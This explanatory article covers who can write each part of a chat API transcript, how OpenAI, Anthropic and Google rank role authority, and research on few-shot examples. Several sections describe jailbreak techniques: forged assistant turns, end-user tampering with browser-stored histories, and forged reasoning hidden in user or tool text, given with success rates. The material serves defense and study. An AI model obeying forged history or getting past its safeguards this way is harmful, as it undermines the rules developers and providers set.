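# Which parts of a conversation transcript developers should be allowed to author

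## How a chat request is built and who writes each part

An application sends a chat request to a language model to get the next reply in a conversation. The request goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software use a model that a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs on its own machines. The developer is the provider's customer who builds the application, and the end user is the person who types into it. The request contains a transcript, an ordered list of messages. Each message has a role, a label for whose message it is: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The assistant role is the model's own, and Google calls it "model".

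The model retains nothing between requests. The API usually doesn't either, so the developer's application has to store the conversation and resend all of it each time the end user adds a message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's API as stateless by default. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* also calls its API stateless, and OpenAI's guide to conversation state tells developers that each text generation request is independent of the others. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a post from the company's security team, says providers chose statelessness because it scales.

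As a side effect, the developer holds the only working copy of the record. The application can shorten, correct, or delete an old answer, or add one the model never gave, and the next request will present the altered version as history. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. Developers have good uses for this freedom, but people have also used it to seek harmful answers, so how much of a transcript developers should be allowed to author is an open question.

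Providers also offer to store the conversation history themselves. Google now recommends an API that stores conversations by default, for 55 days on its paid tier. OpenAI offers stored conversations too. On November 2, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced a beta version of "message threads", which expire five minutes after the last request. All three companies still let developers resend the whole history themselves. Storing a conversation also doesn't establish who wrote each part. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create a conversation*, a developer can start a stored conversation with up to 20 items of their own, including assistant messages.

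### One request, piece by piece

Suppose a bicycle shop runs a support bot. A customer asked where order 4417 was, and the bot looked it up and answered. The customer now asks whether it is too late to change the delivery address. To get a reply, the shop's application sends all of the following.

| Part | In the example | Usual author | Who else could write it | Can the model tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
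| System prompt | The shop's rules on tone and refunds | Developer | An end user, if the application assembles the request in the browser | No |
| User message | Where is order 4417? | End user | Developer | No |
| Reasoning block | The model's working notes, encrypted | Model | Nobody without the provider's key | It doesn't need to: the API can check |
| Tool call | A lookup of order 4417 | Model | Developer | Not from the format |
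| Tool result | Shipped on Tuesday | The shop's order database | Developer, or a stranger whose text the tool fetched | Only if the content looks wrong |
| Assistant turn | The parcel left on Tuesday | Model | Developer, or an end user whose copy of the history the application trusts | Not from the format, sometimes from the content |
| Final user message | Can I still change the address? | End user | Developer | No |

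OpenAI uses the name "developer" message for what most people call the system prompt. In the October 27 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserves the system role for messages it adds itself and notes that developers may not know these messages exist. The model may therefore read text that the developer didn't write, even if the developer wrote the whole request.

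OpenAI uses the user role for whatever end users type and as "a catch-all" for any other data the model needs. Many applications have no end user, only a script that sends in documents and reads back structured answers. The model can't determine which situation it is in, or how the messages it receives relate to anything a person sees on a screen.

A tool result comes from a program, but the program may only be passing on what somebody else wrote. An order lookup returns data from the shop's own database, while a web search returns pages by strangers, whose words then appear in the transcript under the tool label.

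The reasoning block is the only part that a developer handles but cannot write. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the next request. On several recent Claude models, the API also checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before the block have not changed, though for some of these models it does so only on newer accounts. This protection depends on a provider controlling access to the model. Someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can write the reasoning themselves. For example, the software library behind Hugging Face's *Chat templates* has an option that lets them start the model's reasoning with their own text.

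### How the list becomes a single text

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. A formatting rule called the chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence. Commercial providers apply their templates where developers can't see them, but Hugging Face documents how templates work for open models.

The template goes through the messages in order. For each one, a typical format has a special marker that names the role, then the text, then an end marker. After the customer's final question, the template adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model writes from that point until it produces an end marker. If the template leaves out the last opening marker, the model may continue the customer's message instead of replying to it. Each model learns its marker convention in training. Hugging Face compares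 two chat models that started from the same base model: one uses markers around the user's messages, and the other labels every speaker.

Suppose the shop's application edits the bot's earlier answer to promise delivery by Friday. The format doesn't distinguish the edited turn from a real one, because the template puts either between the same two markers and an ordinary text message has no field that records who wrote it. The model also has no memory of the previous request to compare the edited turn with.

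OpenAI's Model Spec defines assistant messages as those "sampled from the language model", but OpenAI later states there that developers may send assistant messages the assistant did not generate, and that the application always sets the role, never the model. In the API reference, OpenAI accurately describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model".

The origin of a turn does affect how a large model continues, because a model's own prose has habits that show in the content. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next token (the entropy of their predictions) while they read different answers in the assistant's place. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model was less uncertain on its own answers than on the other models' answers.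 The gap grew with size, from roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with about 70 billion.

A trace of that kind falls far short of reliable recognition. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text that argued against a model's known preferences, then asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they were placed, and never mistook its own text for planted text.

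Models also use style to identify who is speaking, and sometimes rely on it more than on the markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model associates with a stretch of text. When they put ordinary user messages inside tool markers, the four open-weight models they examined still represented the text mainly as user text. So if a developer writes an assistant turn in the model's usual style, under the assistant marker, the model has very little evidence that the developer wrote it.

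### Inserted turns, prefills, and what a label is worth

A developer can write the assistant's words in two places, which work differently. One is an inserted turn, a complete assistant turn that the model did not generate. It appears somewhere in the history with its end marker, and the model treats it as something already said. In the shop's case, the invented promise of Friday delivery is an inserted turn.

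A prefill is an unfinished assistant turn at the end of the transcript. The template leaves off the end marker, so the model continues from the middle of the sentence. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer writes the start of the answer, up to and including an open bracket, and the model outputs only the letter C. The API returns only the continuation, and the developer's code joins it to the prefill. A prefill fixes how the current reply begins, whereas an inserted turn changes what the model appears to have said earlier.

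Sources define "prefill" differently. Anthropic doesn't count an assistant message as a prefill unless it comes last. In their tests, Wang and colleagues use the word both for replies they cut off after about 25 words and for whole earlier turns they made up. This causes confusion because a provider can reject one and accept the other. Anthropic's current models reject prefills but still accept inserted turns, so a provider that has "removed prefill" may still let developers rewrite the history.

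Authorship is also different from authority. Authorship is about who composed a piece of the transcript. Authority is how much weight the model should give to instructions in that piece, and providers assign it by role. OpenAI gives developer messages more authority than user messages, and gives assistant and tool messages none. A refund rule that the shop's developer writes into the system prompt therefore binds the bot, but the same rule has no formal authority if the developer writes it into an assistant turn.

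Developers therefore don't need assistant turns to give orders, since they already have a stronger channel for that. An assistant turn sets a precedent by showing the model an answer and a tone that are apparently its own, and a system trained to continue text tends to go on in the same way. A rule about authority doesn't obviously cover this kind of influence.

### Who might alter a transcript, and who can stop them

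Three different people might change the record, and arguments about developer authorship often run them together.

In the most ordinary case, a developer acting in good faith trims a long conversation to fit or adds sample answers to show the model what a good answer looks like. OpenAI teaches its customers how to resend a conversation using a knock-knock joke in which the assistant's line is already written. Only the provider can prevent any of this, by refusing assistant messages that it can't trace to its own model.

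A developer who wants harmful output sends a request with exactly the same structure. Again, only the provider can intervene. Microsoft proposes that providers sign conversation histories cryptographically or keep some of the history on their own servers. Applied strictly, either measure catches altered turns regardless of their purpose, including the sample answers. Microsoft also recommends filters on inputs and outputs. These check the text's content, so in principle they can tell the two developers apart, to the extent that the filters are accurate. If the model is open-weight, no provider sees the request. Microsoft considers that case hard to fix completely without redesigning the model's input to accept signatures.

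Tampering by end users is a different problem, which arises because some chat widgets keep the conversation in the visitor's browser and send it back unchecked. A visitor to the bicycle shop could rewrite the bot's last answer as a promise of a full refund, or add a message with the system label, and the shop's server would forward it under the shop's own credentials. The provider would see a normal request from a paying customer. The developer can prevent this by keeping the history on the shop's server, accepting only the new message from the browser, and labeling that message as the user's. The shop can still write its own assistant turns. Microsoft points out that products that hold the conversation on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, are not open to this kind of tampering.

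## How much authority each role carries at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Language models often receive conflicting instructions. For example, the bicycle shop's system prompt may forbid the bot to promise refunds while a customer insists on one. Providers try to settle such conflicts in advance by training their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks roles by whose instructions take priority. OpenAI publishes the most explicit ranking. Anthropic ranks the parties to a conversation more loosely and leaves more to Claude's judgment, and Google publishes little about ranking.

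### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and sets it out in the Model Spec. The company released the newest version on October 29, 2026, announcing it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and reorganized the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. The ranking seems unchanged, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the chain of command as updated too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one and concluded that the hierarchy "remains fundamentally unchanged".

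The detailed rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 27, 2025, give this order, from the top down:

1. **Root.** These are fixed rules in the Spec itself. Nobody can override them in a conversation, and that includes OpenAI.
2. **System.** OpenAI sets these rules too, but it can vary them by product or by the user's age, through the Spec or through system messages that only it can send.
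3. **Developer.** This level covers the developer's messages and some defaults in the Spec that developers can change.
4. **User.** This level covers the end user's messages and some defaults that users or developers can change by saying so.
5. **Guideline.** These are the weakest defaults, mostly about style, and context alone can override them.
6. **No authority.** Assistant messages, tool messages, and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages belong here.

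The model is supposed to first collect every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the plain text of system, developer and user messages, and give each one the authority level of its source. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant, or that looks like a mistake. It should follow the rest. Instructions in text with no authority aren't candidates unless a valid instruction delegates authority to that text, as when a user asks the model to follow the steps on a web page.

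Two of OpenAI's examples show how this order applies. In one, a developer sets the model up as a math tutor that gives hints and never full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the student. In the other, a developer tells a "library assistant" that it can output any book in full. The model should still refuse to reproduce a whole book, because a root rule on creators' rights outranks the developer.

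OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) divides the Model Spec into hard rules and defaults. The hard rules are the root and system levels, and OpenAI says it wants few of them. The defaults are the model's best guesses when nobody has stated a preference, and some change more easily than others. The model can shift its tone without being asked, but its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit instruction, so that everyone can see the change.

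According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it, and added a note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. A new section covers what the model may infer from memories, files and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, preferences that the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. That rule matters for developer-written assistant turns, which influence the model mostly by suggestion rather than explicit instruction.

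### An assistant message need not come from the assistant

In the 2025 text, the role label "specifies the source of each message" and determines how much authority the message has. Developers do write the messages labeled "developer", but the model may not have written those labeled "assistant", because OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never produced. The label still determines how much authority those messages have.

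OpenAI's ranking removes most of the concern about developers forging assistant messages, because those messages have no authority and so give the developer no formal power. OpenAI adds that the model should not let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles. The model isn't supposed to treat a foolish earlier message as binding, whether it wrote the message itself or a developer did.

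Authorship still matters when a message with authority refers back to one without it. OpenAI wants a model that acts on someone's behalf to work within an agreed scope, and its example is a business trip to London. The user asks for flights and a hotel, and the assistant lists what it plans to book, including a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether that looks right. If the user answers yes, that message carries authority, but the terms it approves appear only in the assistant's message. Suppose the developer's application had changed the budget to $8,000 in the stored copy of the assistant's message. The model would then read an approval that the user never gave, and ranking user messages above assistant messages would not prevent this, because the user did say yes.

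Developers could also change a model's default behavior through the assistant messages they write. OpenAI lets contextual cues override guidelines. In its example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A few sample assistant answers written by the developer in a salty tone could reasonably count as a similar cue. That seems harmless, and probably useful, since the developer could have asked for the tone outright. But the same samples shouldn't be able to make the model less truthful, because changing that default requires an explicit instruction.

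OpenAI's new list of risks has no clear category for a forged assistant turn. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the list now separates manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A forged assistant turn comes from the developer but isn't strictly an instruction, and it looks to the model like its own failure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec also now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". The older text used the same word for the model and the label on its messages, which made it awkward to describe an assistant message that the model didn't write.

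### Anthropic's operators, users and channels

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's puts more weight on character and virtue. This difference shows in how Anthropic assigns authority. Anthropic first identifies the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, which it calls principals, and then considers where in the transcript their words appear.

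Anthropic ranks three kinds of principal. Anthropic itself comes first. It exercises its authority mostly through training, and Claude should be suspicious of messages in a conversation that claim to come from the company. Operators, Anthropic's word for developers, come second. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted manager, and follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even if unstated. Users come third, and Claude should treat them by default as trusted adult members of the public.

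Anthropic says its roles do not form a strict hierarchy. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against them. Whatever the system prompt says, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. An operator who asks for something clearly harmful also loses some of the trust operators normally get.

Operators usually write in the system prompt, but Anthropic notes in its constitution that they can also insert text into the conversation. Claude therefore can't assume that everything outside the system prompt comes from a user or from itself. When text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and nothing confirms the claim, Claude should trust it no more than it would trust a user. Anthropic makes an exception for text that asks Claude to be more careful. If the operator permits swearing and an unconfirmed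 message asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would honor that request from a user anyway.

Anthropic also asks Claude to trust an information channel only as much as its security warrants, and never to assume that any channel is fully secure. A channel that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that operators or users can write to. Anthropic's API lets operators write assistant turns, so Claude has reason to treat its apparent past statements as text an operator could have edited. The encrypted reasoning block is much closer to a channel that only Claude can write to. Documents, search results and tool outputs are the least secure of these channels. Claude should treat instructions in them as information about what they contain, and decide for itself what its principals would want done about it.

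Anthropic's API also lets operators change their instructions partway through a conversation by adding system messages, including some that expire after one turn. The bicycle shop could add an ordinary one when a customer logs in and can now be told about past orders. It could use an expiring one for a temporary fact, such as that the courier is at the door and the address can't change for the next few minutes.

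Without such messages, the shop would have to put the update in a user message, where it could look like something a customer had typed, or rewrite the opening system prompt. On several recent Claude models, that rewrite would fail the check that nothing before a reasoning block has changed. A mid-conversation system message leaves the earlier text alone and makes clear who is giving the instruction. It also removes one motive for faking an assistant turn, since the developer can use it to change how the bot behaves from then on.

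### Google's system instruction and two speakers

Google's chat format has fewer labels. A conversation has two roles, user and model, and the API keeps the developer's standing directions separate in a system instruction. Developers can write model turns, as they can at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google's developer documentation describes what each part of a conversation is for but, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't rank the parts by authority. The system instruction is meant to steer the model's behavior across the whole conversation, which suggests that it should usually override a user's conflicting request. Developers have to test what happens when a user or an earlier model turn contradicts it. Google may well train its Gemini models on some internal order, but developers have no published rule to cite when a model follows the wrong instruction.

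| Provider and role | Intended author | Permitted author | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: system | OpenAI | OpenAI | Below root rules, above developers |
| OpenAI: developer | Developer | Developer, sometimes OpenAI | Above users |
| OpenAI: user | End user, or a source of data | Developer can write it too | Above guidelines |
| OpenAI: assistant | Model | Developer can write it too | None |
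| OpenAI: tool | A program | Developer's application supplies it | None, unless a higher instruction delegates some |
| Anthropic: system prompt and later system messages | Operator | Operator | An operator's, within Anthropic's limits |
| Anthropic: user | User | Operator can write it too | A user's, with some protections that operators can't remove |
| Anthropic: assistant | Claude | Operator can write it too | No separate rank; trust depends on how secure the channel is |
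| Anthropic: tool result | A program | Operator's application supplies it | Information, not orders |
| Google: system instruction | Developer | Developer | No published rank |
| Google: user | End user | Developer can write it too | No published rank |
| Google: model | Model | Developer can write it too | No published rank |

### When the bot seems to have agreed to break a rule

Suppose the shop's system prompt tells the bot never to approve a refund without a member of staff. In a later assistant turn, which the developer wrote, the bot agrees to skip the rule once and approve a refund for order 4417. The customer's latest message asks the bot to go ahead.

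Under OpenAI's procedure, the bot should decline the customer's request, because the request is a user instruction and the rule is a developer instruction, which takes precedence. The assistant turn doesn't count as an instruction. It comes after the rule, but a later message replaces an earlier one only at the same level, and assistant messages have no level. The new section on context supports the same result, because even if the model took the turn as a hint that the developer had relaxed the policy, an explicit instruction would override that hint. The bot should presumably also correct the earlier statement, since the customer may have seen it.

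The model would have to do the same thing even if it had really made the promise itself. This is a strength of the design, because the model can behave correctly without detecting a forgery. The drawback is that a developer can't grant an exception through an assistant turn, even if they sincerely mean to. Under the Spec, they can grant it in a new developer message.

The answer is probably the same for Claude, but Claude has to reach it by judgment. Although the operator wrote both the rule and the turn that breaks it, Claude has no good evidence that the operator changed its mind. Operators give instructions in the system prompt, whereas the assistant turn appears as Claude's own words. As far as Claude can tell, a customer could also have written it, if the shop's application trusts a copy of the history in the browser. The turn also loosens a restriction, and Anthropic wants Claude to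 be more cautious about that. Claude should keep to the rule, tell the customer that it can't approve the refund, and suggest contacting the staff. If the shop does want an exception, a mid-conversation system message would give Claude much better grounds for making it.

The two designs may lead to different results if the invented turn makes the bot stricter. For example, the system prompt might allow refunds under $50, while the invented turn has the bot state that it will send every refund to the staff. Under OpenAI's ranking, the turn still has no authority, so the bot should approve a $30 refund. Claude might reasonably follow the stricter policy because little harm follows if the policy is a mistake, though a customer who was owed an immediate $30 refund could disagree that the harm is small.

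Google's documents don't resolve either case. The purpose of a system instruction implies that the refund rule should hold, but a chat model also tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said, and Google hasn't published guidance on which should take priority.

If OpenAI forbids a behavior at root level, or Anthropic rules it out for every operator, a developer can't unlock it by inventing a turn in which the model agrees to it, because the developer couldn't have unlocked it in the system prompt either.

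### Whether models follow the ranking

All of this describes how models should behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and it gives several reasons in the March post. The company writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of its models, so training may lag behind the text. Training sometimes teaches the wrong behavior by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios for the Spec with the post, and it reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. It concedes that a small part of the gain comes from judging old models by rules written after they were built.

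Training models on an explicit hierarchy goes back to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. Later studies, which Ye and colleagues review in their work on role confusion, found the results fragile. When researchers moved an instruction from one role to another, the output often stayed the same. Models trained on fixed pairings of role and task could learn a shortcut that let them pass the test without learning to tell the roles apart. People who attacked models by hand and adapted as they went routinely broke through defenses that had near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks.

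These results have two possible explanations. A model might recognize that a command comes from a web page and obey it anyway, or it might mistake the command for something the user said. Ye and colleagues built classifiers, which they call role probes, to tell these apart. In real conversations, text under the user marker also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on real conversations could simply learn to recognize style. Ye and colleagues instead took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in five different markers in turn, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since only the markers varied, a probe could learn only the trace that a marker leaves in the model's internal activity.

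They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. When they removed all the markers, the figure for the reasoning was 83%, and when they put the entire conversation under the user marker, it was 85%. The probe was trained only to detect markers but also responded to style, which means that the model represents markers and style in much the same way.

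User messages behaved the same way in 200 real conversations across all four models. They scored between about 88% and almost 100% as user text under the user marker. Under a tool marker, they still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool text.

To test whether this matters for safety, Ye and colleagues placed forged reasoning inside a user's message or a tool's output, where it should have little or no authority. They used 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. The attack success rate was between 0% and 4% without the forgery and under standard attacks. With the forgery, it rose above 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. Justifications that made no sense worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the strength of the argument doesn't explain the attack's success. Rewording the forgeries to keep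 the argument but remove the style of a model's reasoning cut the rate from 61% to 10%.

The probes also predicted which attempts would succeed before the model generated any text. Among 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% for those that registered least strongly as the model's own reasoning and 90% for those that registered most strongly. Some of that gap must come from pooling the original forgeries with the reworded ones, which differ in more than one respect. A separate test gives stronger evidence because it varied only the framing around a fixed command hidden in web pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as user text, and the link persisted among framings that were all presented as coming from the user.

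The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they can detect a role only if the model represents it in a fairly simple, linear way. The newest model in the attack tests was GPT-5, so the success rates are weak evidence about what OpenAI sells now. The GPT-5 models resisted attacks better than o4-mini, which suggests that safety training helps. Ye and colleagues think models mostly memorize what known attacks look like, which they agree works up to a point. But a model trained to discount text resembling its own reasoning will also discount its real reasoning. If it treats every request to upload a file as suspect, it will obstruct users who have good reason to ask.

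Ye and colleagues found that models register text less and less as system text the further it is from the start of a conversation, and that adding system markers along the way made no difference. This could explain why long system prompts lose influence. It also means that a provider who wants to add system messages mid-conversation has to train the model to give a new marker weight, not just define one. They didn't probe Claude, so their result doesn't show how well Anthropic has done this.

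The study concerns text whose style contradicts its label, but an invented assistant turn may have a style that matches its label. Ye and colleagues describe the assistant marker as, roughly, a signal that the text is the model's own output, to trust and continue. OpenAI gives the same text no authority. The two can coexist, since a model may use its earlier words as a record without treating them as instructions, but they are in tension whenever the earlier text contains an agreement to do something forbidden.

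## Why developers write complete assistant turns

Developers write complete assistant turns for several ordinary reasons. Some turns record messages that a customer read under the bot's name but that the model didn't generate. Others are invented examples that show the model what a good answer looks like. Anthropic now restricts changes to earlier turns on its newest models because people use such changes to extract Claude's reasoning and train other models on it. But it says that editing earlier turns also has "legitimate applications", and it offers substitutes for the common ones.

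### Words the customer saw but the model didn't write

A bicycle shop's chat window opens with a fixed greeting that asks for an order number. The application displays it without calling the model. The customer types "4417". Unless the application includes the greeting as an assistant turn before that message, the model receives only a bare number, with nothing to show that it answers a request for an order number.

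The shop might also change providers while conversations are still open, or send its hardest questions to a second company's model. It then has to give the new model the other model's answers, because a customer who writes "the second option, please" is choosing from a list in one of them. Anthropic tells developers to append a turn from another provider's model as text and tool calls, and says that Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models reject a tool call made since the user's last message if it lacks a signature from the API. Google strongly discourages developers from adding their own calls, but gives them a way to skip the check when they bring in a conversation from another model. A text turn without a signature causes no error, though Google warns that performance may suffer.

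The developer could instead paste the whole old conversation into one user message. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared this with sending the history as separate messages with roles, testing three small Qwen models on conversations that required tool use over several turns. The models scored about 6% to 8% higher with separate messages. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference came from the format.

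Human staff often take over support chats. For example, an employee of a bike shop might join a chat to settle a dispute over a repair bill, then hand the customer back to the bot. The model needs the employee's messages as context, but none of the standard roles fits an employee. If the application stores the messages as assistant turns, they stay on the shop's side of the conversation, where the customer saw them. However, the model then treats them as its own and may claim to have inspected the bike itself. Starting each of these messages with the employee's name should prevent most of this confusion.

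If the colleague approves a refund and the application stores the approval only as an assistant turn, the model has hardly any more reason to act on it than on the forged approval for order 4417, even if the turn includes the colleague's name. The developer should therefore keep the assistant turn as a record of the chat and confirm the refund in a developer message.

Filters can also make the reply a customer sees differ from the one the model wrote. Suppose the bot's reply includes a different customer's address, and the application removes it before displaying the reply. The stored history should contain the edited version, because the customer's next question will be about what they read, and the model could repeat an address from its own earlier answer. On recent models, this edit can mean losing some of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers who remove personal data to also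 remove every reasoning block after the place where the data first appears. OpenAI's newest models drop reasoning after such edits, and *Using GPT-6.2* warns that answers can get worse and that the model may use extra tokens repeating earlier work.

Finally, a conversation can outgrow the model's limit. If a customer has spent eighty messages planning a custom wheel with the bot, the application can replace the first seventy with a summary, which is called compaction. The developer has to decide who appears to have written the summary. In an assistant turn it looks like a natural recap, but any mistake in it looks like something the model has already established. In a user message, the customer seems to vouch for it. Anthropic thinks compaction by developers is probably the most common practice that its new restrictions disrupt. As a substitute, the API summarizes the older turns and keeps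 the most recent ones word for word.

### A ticket classifier, taught in two ways

In few-shot dialogue, the developer writes sample questions and answers, and the model continues in the same manner. Unlike these other uses, the sample dialogue doesn't record anything that happened. Microsoft describes the technique as a series of example messages between the user and the assistant.

For example, the shop wants to sort support tickets into "delivery", "refund" and "repair", and the developer has prepared two examples. One is about a parcel that hasn't moved for four days, which belongs under "delivery". The other is from a customer who wants their money back because their new chain slips. The shop files it under "repair", because the workshop always looks at a fault before anybody discusses a refund. A model couldn't guess this convention from the category names.

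In the first version, the developer sends each sample ticket as a user message and each label as an assistant turn, followed by the new ticket. The transcript then contains two assistant turns, each with an opening marker, a single word and an end marker. After the third opening marker, another single word is the obvious continuation, so the developer doesn't have to explain that the answer should have no punctuation or commentary.

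In the second version, the developer quotes the same tickets and labels in the system prompt, inside tags that mark them as examples. The transcript now contains one user message and no assistant turns. The model reads a description of the pattern and has to apply it in its own reply. The examples also gain authority because they are part of the developer's instructions.

Only the second version states that the tickets are invented. Leaving this out hardly matters for a classifier that handles one ticket per request, but it could cause real trouble in the shop's support chat. If a sample exchange mentions order 2209 and a real customer then asks for news about their order, the bot might look up 2209. Quoting the examples should reduce this risk but may not remove it. Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking partly by style, so a model might still treat a quoted conversation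 partly as a real one.

Small models can answer much more accurately when developers write examples as chat turns instead of plain text. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested four open models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, giving them two solved examples either as plain text before the question or as earlier chat turns. It tested both formats with four wordings of the instructions. With plain text, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 75% and 78% under three of the wordings and only 37% under the fourth. With chat turns, it scored about 89% under all four. Two smaller models scored between 27% and 59% with plain text and between 72% and 74% with chat turns. The fourth model, Falcon3-3B, scored about 88% with either format.

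The position of quoted examples matters too. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models on eight tasks, moving the same block of five examples between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user message. Placing the examples at the start of the system prompt gave the most consistent gains. Placing them after the user's question changed more than 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. Larger models were generally less sensitive, and the best position varied by model and task. Cobbina and Zhou didn't test real assistant turns, and *Measured or Real?* ran its comparison on models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so neither study shows how much the choice matters for a large commercial model.

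### Whether examples still help

In mathematics, strong models seem to learn little from examples except how to format the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters on two standard sets of problems. The stronger models did best with no examples once Cheng and colleagues corrected an error in the usual scoring script. Adding eight examples, chosen by several methods, mostly gave equal or lower accuracy. Examples had appeared to help because the original script took the last number in a reply as the answer, while models without examples tended to put the answer in a box, as instructed. Older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, still improved a lot with examples.

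Worked examples can reduce the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models problems closely related to each test question, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. One example reduced accuracy on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) by roughly 6% to 16%, and three examples reduced it by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), three examples reduced accuracy by 4% to 8%. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example. In one case, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step about sums of 18 that didn't apply. Accuracy improved when the models first extracted a general lesson from the example and then solved the problem without seeing the example's solution. This method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the competition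 from 34% to 48%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), examples barely changed GPT-5's accuracy at predicting which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. Three examples raised accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at the lowest level of reasoning and lowered it from 61.1% to 60.4% at the highest.

Examples should help more with classification, since the model has to learn somebody else's categories. Even there, the results differ widely between models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones.

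| Model | No examples | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.781 |

The gains for the Gemini and GPT models were too small to be statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B nearly failed without an example, recovered with one and collapsed again with eight. The two other Llama models did best with no examples. Dwivedi and Soni found that their first script for reading the answers had badly understated Llama 3.3 70B's scores, but the scores still dropped with examples after they fixed the script. They wrote the examples into the prompt as plain text, a format that *Measured or Real?* found hurt small models. Some of the losses in the table may therefore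 come from this format, and presenting the examples as chat turns might have avoided them.

The same doubt applies to a result for a much newer model, GPT-5.4. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the model had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard examples, it got 83 of 154 cases right and answered yes almost every time. Without examples, it got 143 right. *Confidently Wrong* attributes the failure to the prompt's format, since the model could clearly do the task.

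A single example can lower a model's accuracy. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that the first example accounted for 86% to 100% of the total accuracy loss in three small models that read both images and text. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), examples did not consistently help GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash judge how students prefer to learn, and sometimes made GPT-4o worse.

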